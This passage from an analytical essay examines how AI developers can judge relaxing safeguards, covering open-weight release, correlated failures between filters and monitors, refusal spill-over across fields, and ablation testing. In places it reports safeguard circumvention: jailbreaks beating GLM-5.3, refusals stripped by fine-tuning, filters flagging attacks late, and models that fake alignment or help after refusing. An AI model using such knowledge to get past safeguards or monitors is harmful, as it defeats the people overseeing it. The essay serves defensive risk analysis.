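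Sunstein's 2008 essay adds a different sense of irreversibility, unrelated to options. When a species dies out, people lose something that no sum of money can replace, even if they would put a price on preventing the loss. He claims that such things are different in kind, not that they are infinitely valuable. A developer can reflect this difference by reporting expected deaths separately from lost working time and stolen money, so that whoever approves the relaxation sees what they are trading off.

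### Caution has permanent costs too

Refusing to relax a safeguard can also cause irreversible harm. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 but acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. If the filter delays a treatment, patients may die waiting for it, and lifting the filter later won't undo those deaths.

Sunstein accepts the general point. Cutting fossil fuel use may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry permanent risks of their own, and nobody can recover the money spent on the new equipment. The same theory has therefore led people to opposite conclusions about climate change. Richard Posner, an American judge, saw early emissions cuts as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Others concluded that uncertainty was a reason to invest less for now, because the investment was irreversible.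 Sunstein favored earlier action, but he first weighed the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

Suppose the developer in the invented example put the benefit of relaxing at 10 per period because it counted only its customers' saved time, and that the true figure is 14 once delayed treatments are counted. Relaxing irrevocably is then worth 13 and waiting 12.6, so waiting is no longer the better option.

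Deaths from a delay build up month by month and stop when the delay ends, whereas a pandemic may kill millions after one mistake. Defenders of precaution can point to this difference, but whether a safeguard is worth keeping also depends on how much it lowers the chance of a pandemic. Suppose a filter delays research that would save 1,000 lives a year. If it also lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by one in 1,000, it prevents 10,000 expected deaths a year and is clearly worth keeping. If it lowers that chance by only one in 10 million, it prevents one expected death a year while the delay causes 1,000, yet someone who considered only the size of the pandemic would still keep it.

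A better reply is that the developer seldom has to choose between full relaxation and none. If the benefit is 14, the limited trial is worth 25.1, about twice as much as either alternative. The objection is therefore a strong argument against waiting idly but a much weaker one against relaxing in small steps.

### Trial or evidence first

In the example, the trial and the wait teach the developer the same thing, so the choice between them depends only on the first period. The trial is better if

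gain during the trial > chance that the relaxation is dangerous × worst loss during the trial

With a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of danger, the worst loss has to stay below 100. That loss depends on how fast harm can build up and how long the developer takes to notice it and restore the safeguard.

A developer may therefore try relaxing a safeguard if it would notice any serious harm and could restore the safeguard while the loss was still small enough to accept. Otherwise, it should have evidence of safety before relaxing the safeguard. The table applies this rule to some of the safeguards described earlier.

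| Safeguard to relax | What could happen before the developer restores it | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on school-level biology | The model repeats what textbooks contain | Trial |
| Filter on finding software flaws, for a vetted team | A thief obtains attack code, some of which later fixes defeat | Small trial with strong logins and close monitoring |
| Filter on making viruses more contagious | A single answer contributes to a pandemic | Evidence first |
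| Provider's stored logs | Harm continues unnoticed | Evidence first that someone else would notice |
| Isolation of a model under test | The model attacks outside systems before staff react | Evidence first |

The developer would learn from the logs that the trial was going badly. If it stops storing them, it should expect no reported incidents whether or not harm is occurring. The risk of stopping is easy to misjudge because the developer can resume storage whenever it likes and nobody is hurt at the moment it stops.

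A developer can gather enough evidence to relax a safeguard without being certain that doing so is safe. In the example, if tests brought the chance of danger from 10% down to below about 7%, relaxing irrevocably would be worth more than waiting another period to find out for certain. For a loss ten times as large, the chance would have to be below about 0.7%. The evidence a developer needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the loss, and shrinks as the benefits lost by waiting increase. The developer should also set a deadline and a budget for collecting evidence, because otherwise the decision tends to be put off indefinitely, and the people who needed the model go without it.

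### Publishing a model's weights

Open-weight release, which lets anyone download a model's weights, is the clearest case in which a trial is impossible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls it one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. Anthropic was able to shut off Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 because it had kept the weights.

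Releasing a model's weights also removes most safeguards at once. Identity checks, filters on the developer's servers and stored logs only work when requests pass through the developer. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can trivially disable it. Trained refusals remain, but people can remove them by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on their own examples. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international expert review, cited research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to resist such tampering. One skilled person can do this and upload the modified model for everyone else to use.

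On 14 August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. Selected security partners would use the model in controlled settings during that time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model after release. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training goes with the weights, which became public on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

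Outside tests suggest that the two weeks achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards most of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers reached similar conclusions. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers also weakened the refusals in a copy of the model, which still performed most normal tasks.

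Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, present the same release as an example of good practice because the company finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights. That order was right, but the way vetted partners use a model in a controlled setting can't show what strangers will do with their own copies, and what a developer learns is useful only if a bad result can change the decision. Z.ai either failed to discover in its evaluations how easily people could get past the safeguards, or knew and released the weights anyway.

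The framework's own rules are stricter, and allow full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for copies stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for malicious purposes. The developer therefore has to attack its own model before release with the tools a well-resourced outsider would have, and judge the most dangerous version it can produce. Tse and colleagues also recommend removing hazardous material from the training data, because users can't easily reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. They cite studies in which removing this material resisted later tampering far better than safeguards added after training, although someone can still supply the missing information in a request. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends that developers tie release to concrete, testable safety criteria and defer it when a model fails them.

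Keeping weights closed also has drawbacks. Hugging Face's staff could use GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because its weights were public. Open weights let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and outside researchers check a developer's safety claims. Z.ai argued that a few companies should not control strong defensive tools, and that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have them too.

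Restricted access can provide some of these benefits while keeping the later choice open. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The benefit was large and Anthropic could still reverse its decision to grant access, but the benefit went to the organisations that Anthropic selected.

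The head start was also short. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and in one test of attacks on Google's Chrome browser it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If someone else will publish an equally capable model in five months, a developer that withholds its own prevents about five months of misuse, and defenders have to use that time to fix vulnerabilities.

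Developers can argue for releasing a model on the grounds that its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing models, is small. When OpenAI assessed how well its gpt-oss models resisted tampering before their release in August 2025, the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (2026) notes that other open-weight models performed about as well, so by this measure the release added little risk. The argument is valid for a single release, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up to a large one. Developers can later withdraw access to a closed model but not to open weights, so before releasing open weights they should compare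 the total risk with a fixed limit as well as with the previous release.

Losing a wisdom tooth, in Sunstein's example, is irreversible but fairly harmless. The same is true of releasing a model that remains too weak to help with anything dangerous even after skilled people have tampered with it, and demanding years of proof that it is safe would only delay the benefits. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the evidence of safety has to be very strong, because a developer that discovers the danger after release can only help others limit the damage, for example by fixing vulnerable software or persuading companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

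## Finding out which safeguards depend on each other

Before relaxing a safeguard, a developer has to work out what it was doing, which depends on the safeguards around it. Removing a filter may change little if another filter does the same job, but removing a safeguard that three others rely on may disable them all without the developer noticing. The developer can check for both situations beforehand by mapping which safeguards protect against each harm and what each one needs to work.

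### Mapping the safeguards against one harm

The map starts from the harm because a safeguard can be vital against one harm and useless against another. Identity checks keep some criminals away, but they don't stop a model from deleting a customer's files by mistake. For each harm, the developer lists the safeguards that could prevent it, then the data, people, software and other safeguards that each one depends on. The developer then crosses out the safeguards it plans to relax, along with everything that depends on them, and looks at what is left.

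In an invented example, a developer wants to lift the filter on hacking requests for a security company and stop storing the company's conversations. The risk is that a thief uses one of the company's accounts to get working attack code.

| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Login with a physical security key | Staff who look after their keys, and a help desk that replaces them only for the right person | Still works |
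| Filter on hacking requests | A classifier that recognises the request, and updates when attackers find new jailbreaks | Gone |
| Trained refusals | A model that the developer has not retrained to be more permissive | Still work |
| Review of conversations | Stored requests and answers, and enough staff to read what the software flags | Gone |
| Account suspension | Someone who notices the misuse and reports it | Works only if the customer notices |

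The developer meant to give up a filter and some storage. It has also lost the review, and it can now suspend a thief's account only if the customer alerts it. If the thief got in by persuading the help desk to issue a new key, the login has also failed as a safeguard. The trained refusals are then the only safeguard on the list that can stop the attack without the customer's help.

Some dependencies are easy to overlook because they concern how much work one safeguard leaves for another. Suppose staff can read 200 flagged conversations a day, and the software flags 100 while the filter is on. If lifting the filter raises that number to 1,000, staff can still read only 200, so their chance of catching any one attack falls to 20% even though the review process hasn't changed.

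### Four ways in which safeguards affect each other

Two safeguards are backups for each other if either could stop the harm alone. For example, a hacker may disguise a request for malicious code well enough to get it past the classifier that reads requests, but the classifier that reads answers may still recognise the code as malicious. If a developer removes either classifier, nothing catches what the other misses.

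One safeguard depends on another if it can't work without it. Staff can't review conversations that nobody stored, so a developer that stops storing them also ends the review. Sometimes the effect is delayed. If a developer uses stored logs to repair a filter, the filter may work as well as ever on the day the repairs stop but much worse six months later.

Safeguards that run on separate software can still share a weakness. An attacker posing as a defender may convince the model that the work is legitimate, and the same cover story may convince the employee who reads the conversation the next day. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safeguards.

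Spill-over happens when relaxing a safeguard in one field weakens it in another. For example, making a model more willing to answer chemistry questions may also make it refuse fewer biology questions. This is the hardest relation to spot on a map, because nobody decided to change the biology refusals and their row looks the same as before.

Two safeguards can be related in several of these ways at once. For example, a filter and a log review back each other up against a jailbreak, but the filter also depends on the logs because developers use them to fix it, and one convincing cover story may get past both.

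### Why the number of layers says little

Suppose two layers of protection each miss 10% of serious attempts. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, 1% of serious attempts (10% of 10%) will get through both.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a cover story that works on both. That cause accounts for 2% of all attempts, and all of these get through. Each layer misses another 8% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide only by chance:

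share that gets through both = 0.02 + 0.08² = 2.64%

| Share of each layer's misses with a common cause | Gets through both layers | Gets through after the developer removes one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| A fifth | 2.64% | 10% |
| Half | 5.25% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

In every row, each of the two layers misses 10% of attempts, but the share that gets through both varies tenfold. With 1,000 attempts a year, a developer that assumes the layers are independent expects 10 to succeed, when the true number may be 26. Removing one layer raises the number to 100 whether or not the layers shared a weakness. That is ten times as many successful attempts if the number was 10, or about four times as many if it was 26, though the developer may think that going from two layers to one gives up half of its protection.

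In the last row, the developer loses no protection by removing the layer. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish this case from the others, because each layer misses 10% of attempts on its own in every row. The developer has to measure how many attempts get past both layers.

The same problem arises when a developer replaces a safeguard. Suppose two independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, and the developer swaps one for a compensating control that also misses 10%. If a fifth of the new control's misses share a cause with the remaining layer's misses, 2.64 times as many attempts get through, even though the number of layers and each layer's miss rate are unchanged.

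Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, gives the general rule for any number of layers:

share that gets through all layers ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Here γ is the chance that the common cause is present, and each ε is the share that one layer misses when that cause is absent. In the example γ is 2% and each ε is 8%, which gives almost the same answer as before. Extra layers shrink only the product of the ε terms. With a third layer that has the same weakness, about 2.05% still gets through, and even with ten layers the developer can't show that the figure is below 2%. With two layers, halving each ε would lower the total from 2.64% to 2.16%, while halving γ would lower it to 1.64%.

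A developer that knows nothing about what its layers share can safely claim only that the combination misses no more than its best layer does. For the two layers in the example, that upper limit is 10%.

### What chemical plants count as a layer

Engineers at chemical plants have faced this problem too. In the 1990s several companies developed layers-of-protection analysis, a simplified way of estimating how often an accident will happen. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) at the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, analysts pick one accident scenario and estimate how often the event that starts it occurs. They multiply that frequency by the chance that each protection layer fails when needed, then check whether the resulting accident frequency is low enough. Multiplying is valid only if the layers are independent, so an independent protection layer must be able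 to stop the accident regardless of what started it and what the other layers do.

British regulators and fuel companies wrote detailed rules for this after an overfilled gasoline tank caused an enormous explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005. Their 2009 report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, requires every layer of protection to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. A high-level alarm on a tank isn't a layer by itself, because somebody has to hear it and be able to close a valve or shut off a pump.

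If two proposed layers share a sensor, an operator or a valve, the analyst can count only one of them under the basic method. Analysts may use a looser test of "sufficient" independence, but only after studying in detail how each part could fail. A layer is auditable if operators keep testing it, including the people in it, to check that it still works.

In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) of the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, applies the rules to an imaginary tank that a ship is filling. The tank has three layers of protection: an alarm that relies on the main level gauge, a worker who checks the level by other means, and a separate automatic shut-off. Each has a one in ten chance of failing. If staff open the valves to the wrong tank, all three layers count, and the chance that they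 all fail is one in 1,000. If the accident starts because the main gauge sticks, the alarm fails too and does not count. The chance that the other two fail is one in 100, so the same equipment gives a tenth of the protection.

AI developers can apply the same rule by asking how an attack begins. The login for an exempt account is an obstacle to a stranger with a public account. If the attacker has already stolen the exempt account, the developer should not count the login as protection, or any reviewer who trusts a conversation because it comes from an approved user.

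Chambers also shows why examining only the most likely route to an accident is a mistake. The imaginary tank can overflow in five ways. To bring the risk from the worst one down to the target, the plant would need an extra safety device that fails no more than about 1.7% of the time. When Chambers adds up all five, the limit falls to about 0.46%, so the device has to be nearly four times as reliable. A developer should likewise add up the risk from jailbreaks, stolen accounts and malicious staff before deciding whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

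An AI safeguard must act in time to count as a layer, which rules out some that look like layers. Reviewing conversations the next morning counts as a layer against a propaganda campaign that needs weeks of posts, but not against a thief who copies attack code overnight.

Engineers disagree about how strict the independence rule should be. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent*, a 2008 conference paper, notes that layers are often "almost" independent. They have separate components but share an electricity supply, or a location where one fire could destroy both. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* argues that treating such layers as independent may be too optimistic, while giving one of them no credit may be too pessimistic. In the two-layer example, assuming independence gives 1%, giving one layer no credit gives 10%, and the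 true figure is 2.64%.

It is usually better to start by assuming that AI safeguards depend on each other. An attacker will look for a single weakness that disables more than one of them, whereas a gauge in an industrial plant sticks by accident. Developers also have little data on how often new filters fail, while plants have years of records for valves and gauges.

### How often AI safeguards fail together

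The few measurements available suggest that AI safeguards tend to miss the same things. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises a test of seven jailbreak defences on one open-weight model. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of defences that the researchers could compare. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two defences always fail together.

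Eslamimehr gives a formula that turns a correlation into a miss rate. For two layers that each miss 10%, it reduces to

share that gets through both = 1% + 9% × correlation

If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.30 between their misses would let 3.7% past both, and a correlation of 0.75 would let 7.75% past both. The defences in the test did not all miss 10%, so these figures only indicate the scale. Still, the lowest correlation would let through almost four times the 1% expected if the defences were independent.

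The correlations seem to come mostly from differences in prompt difficulty, since almost all of them disappeared when the researchers compared only prompts of similar difficulty. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) supports this. It tested two probes, small classifiers that look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity. Both read the same model and learned from the same examples, so they had more reason to fail together than any other pair in the study. Their correlation was the highest, at 0.646, but only 0.026 above the study's baseline.

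Difficult prompts can make two layers fail together even if the layers share no components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and each layer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 55% of them. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If the misses were independent across all harmful requests, 1% would get through both layers. Because they are independent only within each group, 3.25% get through. An attacker who learns which requests are hard will send only those, and about 30% of them will get through.

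Building a layer differently may therefore help less than a developer hopes, unless the new layer works well on the requests that the other layers tend to get wrong. A layer that uses different information is more likely to do so. For example, a login check doesn't depend on the wording of a request, so rewording the request won't get a user past it.

Software engineers learned a similar lesson when Knight and Leveson had people write separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes later studies in which AI models wrote the programs. One study of twelve models and 224 problems found that a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than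 half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

An AI model that monitors another may miss the same mistakes that the other model makes. *Evaluate the Stack* cites evidence that models which share more errors are worse at overseeing each other, and that models from different companies give the same wrong answer in most of the cases that both get wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. A developer that replaces a human reviewer with an AI monitor may therefore keep the same number of safeguards but lose the one most likely to catch the model's mistakes.

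### Shared failures among alignment methods

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask the same question about alignment methods, which are meant to keep an AI system from causing harm by shaping its behavior. They begin with ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, it is still 10%.

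They then compare seven real or proposed methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are inexpensive: training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail if a model learned early on to pretend to share its developers' goals, or if judging an answer turned out to be little easier than producing one. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model that behaved well in training behaved dangerously in new situations.

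Some combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think the only weakness these two methods clearly share is the danger from new situations. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different conditions from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

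Suppose a filter misses 10% of attempts and a developer can add one of two controls. Control A misses only 5%, but the filter misses all of those attempts too, so 5% get through both. Control B misses 20%, but its misses are unrelated to the filter's, so only 2% get through both. Although B misses four times as many attempts as A, adding it to the filter lets less than half as many through.

Dung and Mai assessed each method by reasoning about it, without measuring any failures, and they describe the analysis as highly exploratory. Their table shows whether a condition could defeat a method but not how likely it is to do so, so readers can't calculate a common-cause share from it. They also leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which are among the safeguards a developer is most likely to relax for a customer, so the paper gives little direct guidance on any particular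 relaxation. Developers can still use its practice of asking, for each safeguard, under what conditions it would fail and which others would fail in the same conditions.

### When relaxing one field loosens another

The clearest measurements of spill-over come from attempts to let a model answer professionals in one field while still refusing in others. In a forerunner of this work, *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a written description of what a particular customer may see. A game company might allow blood and dead bodies, for instance, but not severed limbs. In their design, an authorised person at the customer proposes the description, the provider reviews it, and ordinary users can't change it.

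The control was useful but imperfect. In the main automatic test, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model that followed written instructions without the new training gave helpful, permitted answers 23.7% of the time and helpful but forbidden ones 2.0% of the time. With the training, these figures rose to 52.0% and 5.2%. When descriptions involved kinds of risk that the researchers had left out of the training, 8.0% of responses were helpful but forbidden. The trained model also had trouble with requests that mixed permitted and forbidden material.

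In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect separately for each field. They compared the PALETTE method with an earlier one, CAST. Both adjust a model to refuse less in a chosen field. The table shows the share of questions Llama 3.1 refused in each field. The general category covers violence, hate, disinformation, sexual content and illegal activity.

| Field relaxed | Method | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harms |
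|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Chemistry | PALETTE | 0.072 | 0.752 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Chemistry | CAST | 0.225 | 0.461 | 0.496 | 0.791 |
| Biology | PALETTE | 0.877 | 0.101 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Biology | CAST | 0.348 | 0.359 | 0.410 | 0.739 |
| Cybersecurity | PALETTE | 0.935 | 0.854 | 0.029 | 0.852 |
| Cybersecurity | CAST | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.041 | 0.718 |

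When Tan and colleagues used PALETTE to relax the chemistry safeguard, the refusal rate for chemistry questions fell from 0.964 to 0.072, as intended. The rate for biology also fell, from 0.933 to 0.752, but the rate for cybersecurity did not. Relaxing chemistry with CAST lowered the biology rate further, to 0.461. CAST did even worse when they relaxed cybersecurity, because the model then refused chemistry questions less often than cybersecurity ones.

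PALETTE is the more precise method, but a small drop in the refusal rate can mean a large proportional rise in the requests a model answers. Relaxing the chemistry safeguard raised the share of biology questions that the model did not refuse from 6.7% to 24.8%, a factor of 3.7. Relaxing the cybersecurity safeguard raised the share for general harmful requests from 0.7% to 14.8%, a factor of about 21. A developer that checked only the neighbouring sciences would have missed that increase.

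Not every answer is useful to an attacker. Tan and colleagues also checked whether the answers were correct, counting refusals as wrong. With PALETTE, the model answered 54% of questions correctly in the science fields that they meant to relax and an average of 7% in those that they did not, so the spill-over gave users much less correct information than the refusal rates alone suggest. With CAST, the figures were 45% and 41%, so users got almost as much help in the forbidden fields as in the permitted ones.

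Spill-over can also happen within a field. Tan and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model using the earlier project's descriptions, including the game company's. The original model handled 97.9% of the company's forbidden requests correctly. The figure was 95.8% with PALETTE but only 22.9% with CAST, so a developer that used CAST to permit some game violence would also have permitted most of the requests the company had forbidden.

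These experiments used small open-weight models, so the percentages probably don't carry over to a model such as Fable 5. The pattern is still a reason to retest other fields after every change to a model's refusals, using each combination of permissions a customer will have. Tan and colleagues combined permissions successfully in several tests, but warn that closely related fields may interfere with each other. They also found that refusals in a related field were most likely to weaken when they had left that field out of the examples of what the model should keep refusing.

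A developer that relaxes chemistry safeguards for a group of chemists should therefore also estimate the risk from the extra biology answers. If it would not trust the group with those answers, it can keep a biology filter outside the model, where changes to the model's refusals don't affect the filter.

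## Testing what each safeguard contributes

A map of how safeguards depend on each other is guesswork until the developer tests it. In a test, people or automated attackers try to misuse the system with a safeguard on and then off, and the developer compares how much harm they could have done in each case.

### Counting completed tasks instead of refusals

A developer can measure a model's refusal rate within an hour by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests, but that rate can overstate or understate how much protection the refusals provide.

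A test that only counts refusals can score a response as a success even when the model refuses and then helps anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a scenario in which the model declined to name a dose of an injected drug, then gave specific details about injecting more safely.

A model may also answer a harmful request without giving useful help. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher published what looked like successful jailbreaks. Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's claim that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product, so an independent check would have been more convincing. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) included such a check. It ran hundreds of thousands of automated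 attempts against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful aims, and had every apparent success judged a second time.

Developers need to check how much of an attack the model finished before a filter flagged it, as well as how many attempts the filter flagged. When Anthropic had its model try to build attacks on the Chrome browser, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns of work.

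It is better to count harmful tasks that testers complete, and to record who the testers were, how much effort they needed and how far they would have got with other tools. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes "human uplift" tests that make the last comparison, setting people who use an AI system against people who use existing tools such as internet search. In an invented example, the same kind of tester gets these results:

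| Tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Best other tools | 10% |
| Model with filter | 12% |
| Model without filter | 60% |

Without the filter, the model adds 50 percentage points to what the testers could already do. With it, the model adds 2, so the filter prevents 48 points of uplift. If another company releases a model that lets the same people complete 55% of the tasks, the filter then prevents at most 5 points, even though it blocks as many requests as before.

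The tasks must be ones that the model could do without safeguards, because otherwise a failure can't be attributed to the safeguard being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company chose hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete. In the September tests, software checked whether the attacker had reached its goal, for example whether the files in a closed test environment were encrypted. A separate grader looked for attackers that had passed the check by cheating.

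### Switching off one safeguard

An ablation test compares outcomes with one safeguard on and off while everything else stays the same. The developer first sets the tasks and the measure of success. It then assigns testers at random to one of the two versions and gives both groups the same time and tools. If the same people attack both versions, half of them should start with each, because what they learn on one will help them with the other. The difference in completed tasks is what the safeguard adds to the ones that stayed on.

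Outside testers can measure what each safeguard contributes only if the developer gives them versions with safeguards missing. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave US and British government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers can also use the unprotected version to see what a fully harmful answer looks like, so they can judge how much of it gets past the safeguards.

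Anthropic's September tests included a near-ablation of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 0.47% with the one Anthropic uses in its own app. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from zero to 0.34% with the prompt. Both versions ran without the filters normally used to protect the model, so the comparison measures only what the prompt adds to the model's training. If the filters would have caught the harmful responses that the prompt prevented, the prompt adds much less in practice.

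Some comparisons that look like ablations change two things at once. In June, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get several models to complete its hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Fable 5's filters may not account for the whole drop, because the models also had different training. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would isolate the safeguards better, because the two are the same model.

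When a safeguard falls back to a weaker model, the developer also has to count the harmful tasks that model can complete. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards built a working attack in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Fable 5's filters pass this kind of work to Opus 4.8, so in that test they lower the success rate by about 80 percentage points rather than 88. Nobody was trying to get past the filters, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would hold up against an attacker.

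### Switching off two safeguards together

Suppose a developer has one filter that checks requests and another that checks answers, and either alone would catch most attacks. When the developer removes only the request filter, the share of harmful tasks that testers complete rises from 5% to 6%. Removing only the answer filter has the same effect. Each filter seems to add little protection, so the developer removes both, and the share rises to 60%.

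A two-by-two design avoids this mistake by testing all four combinations. With invented numbers:

| | Answer filter on | Answer filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter on | 5% | 6% |
| Request filter off | 6% | 60% |

If the two effects simply added up, removing both filters would raise the share to 7%. The gap between that and the true figure is the interaction:

interaction = both off − first off − second off + both on = 60 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 53 points

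The same four measurements can reveal other relations between safeguards.

| Relation between the two safeguards | Both on | First off | Second off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough alone | 5% | 6% | 6% | 60% |
| One can't work without the other | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| They fail independently | 1% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Stored logs and the staff who review them fit the middle row. Removing either one causes a 15-point loss, and removing both causes the same 15-point loss, so a developer that adds up the results of separate tests will count the loss twice. In the bottom row, adding underestimates the loss. Each removal multiplies successful attacks by ten, so removing both multiplies them by 100, whereas adding the two increases would predict an attack success rate of only 19%. A large interaction therefore doesn't prove that two safeguards duplicate each other, and the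 developer should look at all four results before interpreting it.

Five safeguards can be turned on or off in 32 combinations, which is usually too many to test thoroughly. Removing two at a time requires only ten tests, and a map of dependencies can show which pairs matter most. These tests can still miss a case in which any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent harm, because removing two leaves the third in place. The developer should always test the exact combination it plans to give the customer.

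### How many attempts a test needs

A safeguard that never fails in a test may still fail often enough to matter. If it fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

highest plausible failure rate after n attempts without a failure ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 attempts with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If attackers made 100,000 similar attempts in a year, up to about 300 could succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

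Comparing two versions takes even more attempts when the difference is small. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

| Miss rates to tell apart | Attempts needed for each version |
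|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,150 |
| 2% and 10% | about 130 |

If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 3%, 50% more attacks succeed. A developer that made only 500 attempts on each version would miss this increase about five times out of six, and might then report "no significant difference". The developer should decide in advance how large an increase it would accept, and relax the safeguard only if the test rules out a larger one.

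In the two-by-two example, the most dangerous result also takes the fewest attempts to find, provided the developer tests the combination that produces it. The developer would need thousands of attempts to tell 5% from 6%, but a couple of dozen on each version would almost certainly reveal the jump to 60%.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts tend to come in clusters. Anthropic tested its filters on 410 browser attacks, which involved only 41 flaws with ten attempts at each. If something about one flaw hides an attack from the filter, it may hide all ten attempts. Requests from the same tester are also clustered. If 20 people send 100 requests each and every request fails, the rule of three puts the success rate at no more than 0.15% of requests, but up to 14% of similar people might still succeed. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer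 worried about who could break the filter.

### Attackers who learn as they go

An attacker learns something about the filter from each blocked attempt and can repeat whatever gets through. A filter may stop 1,000 attempts in a row and then almost none of the next 1,000, so its average miss rate is a poor guide to how many later attempts it will stop.

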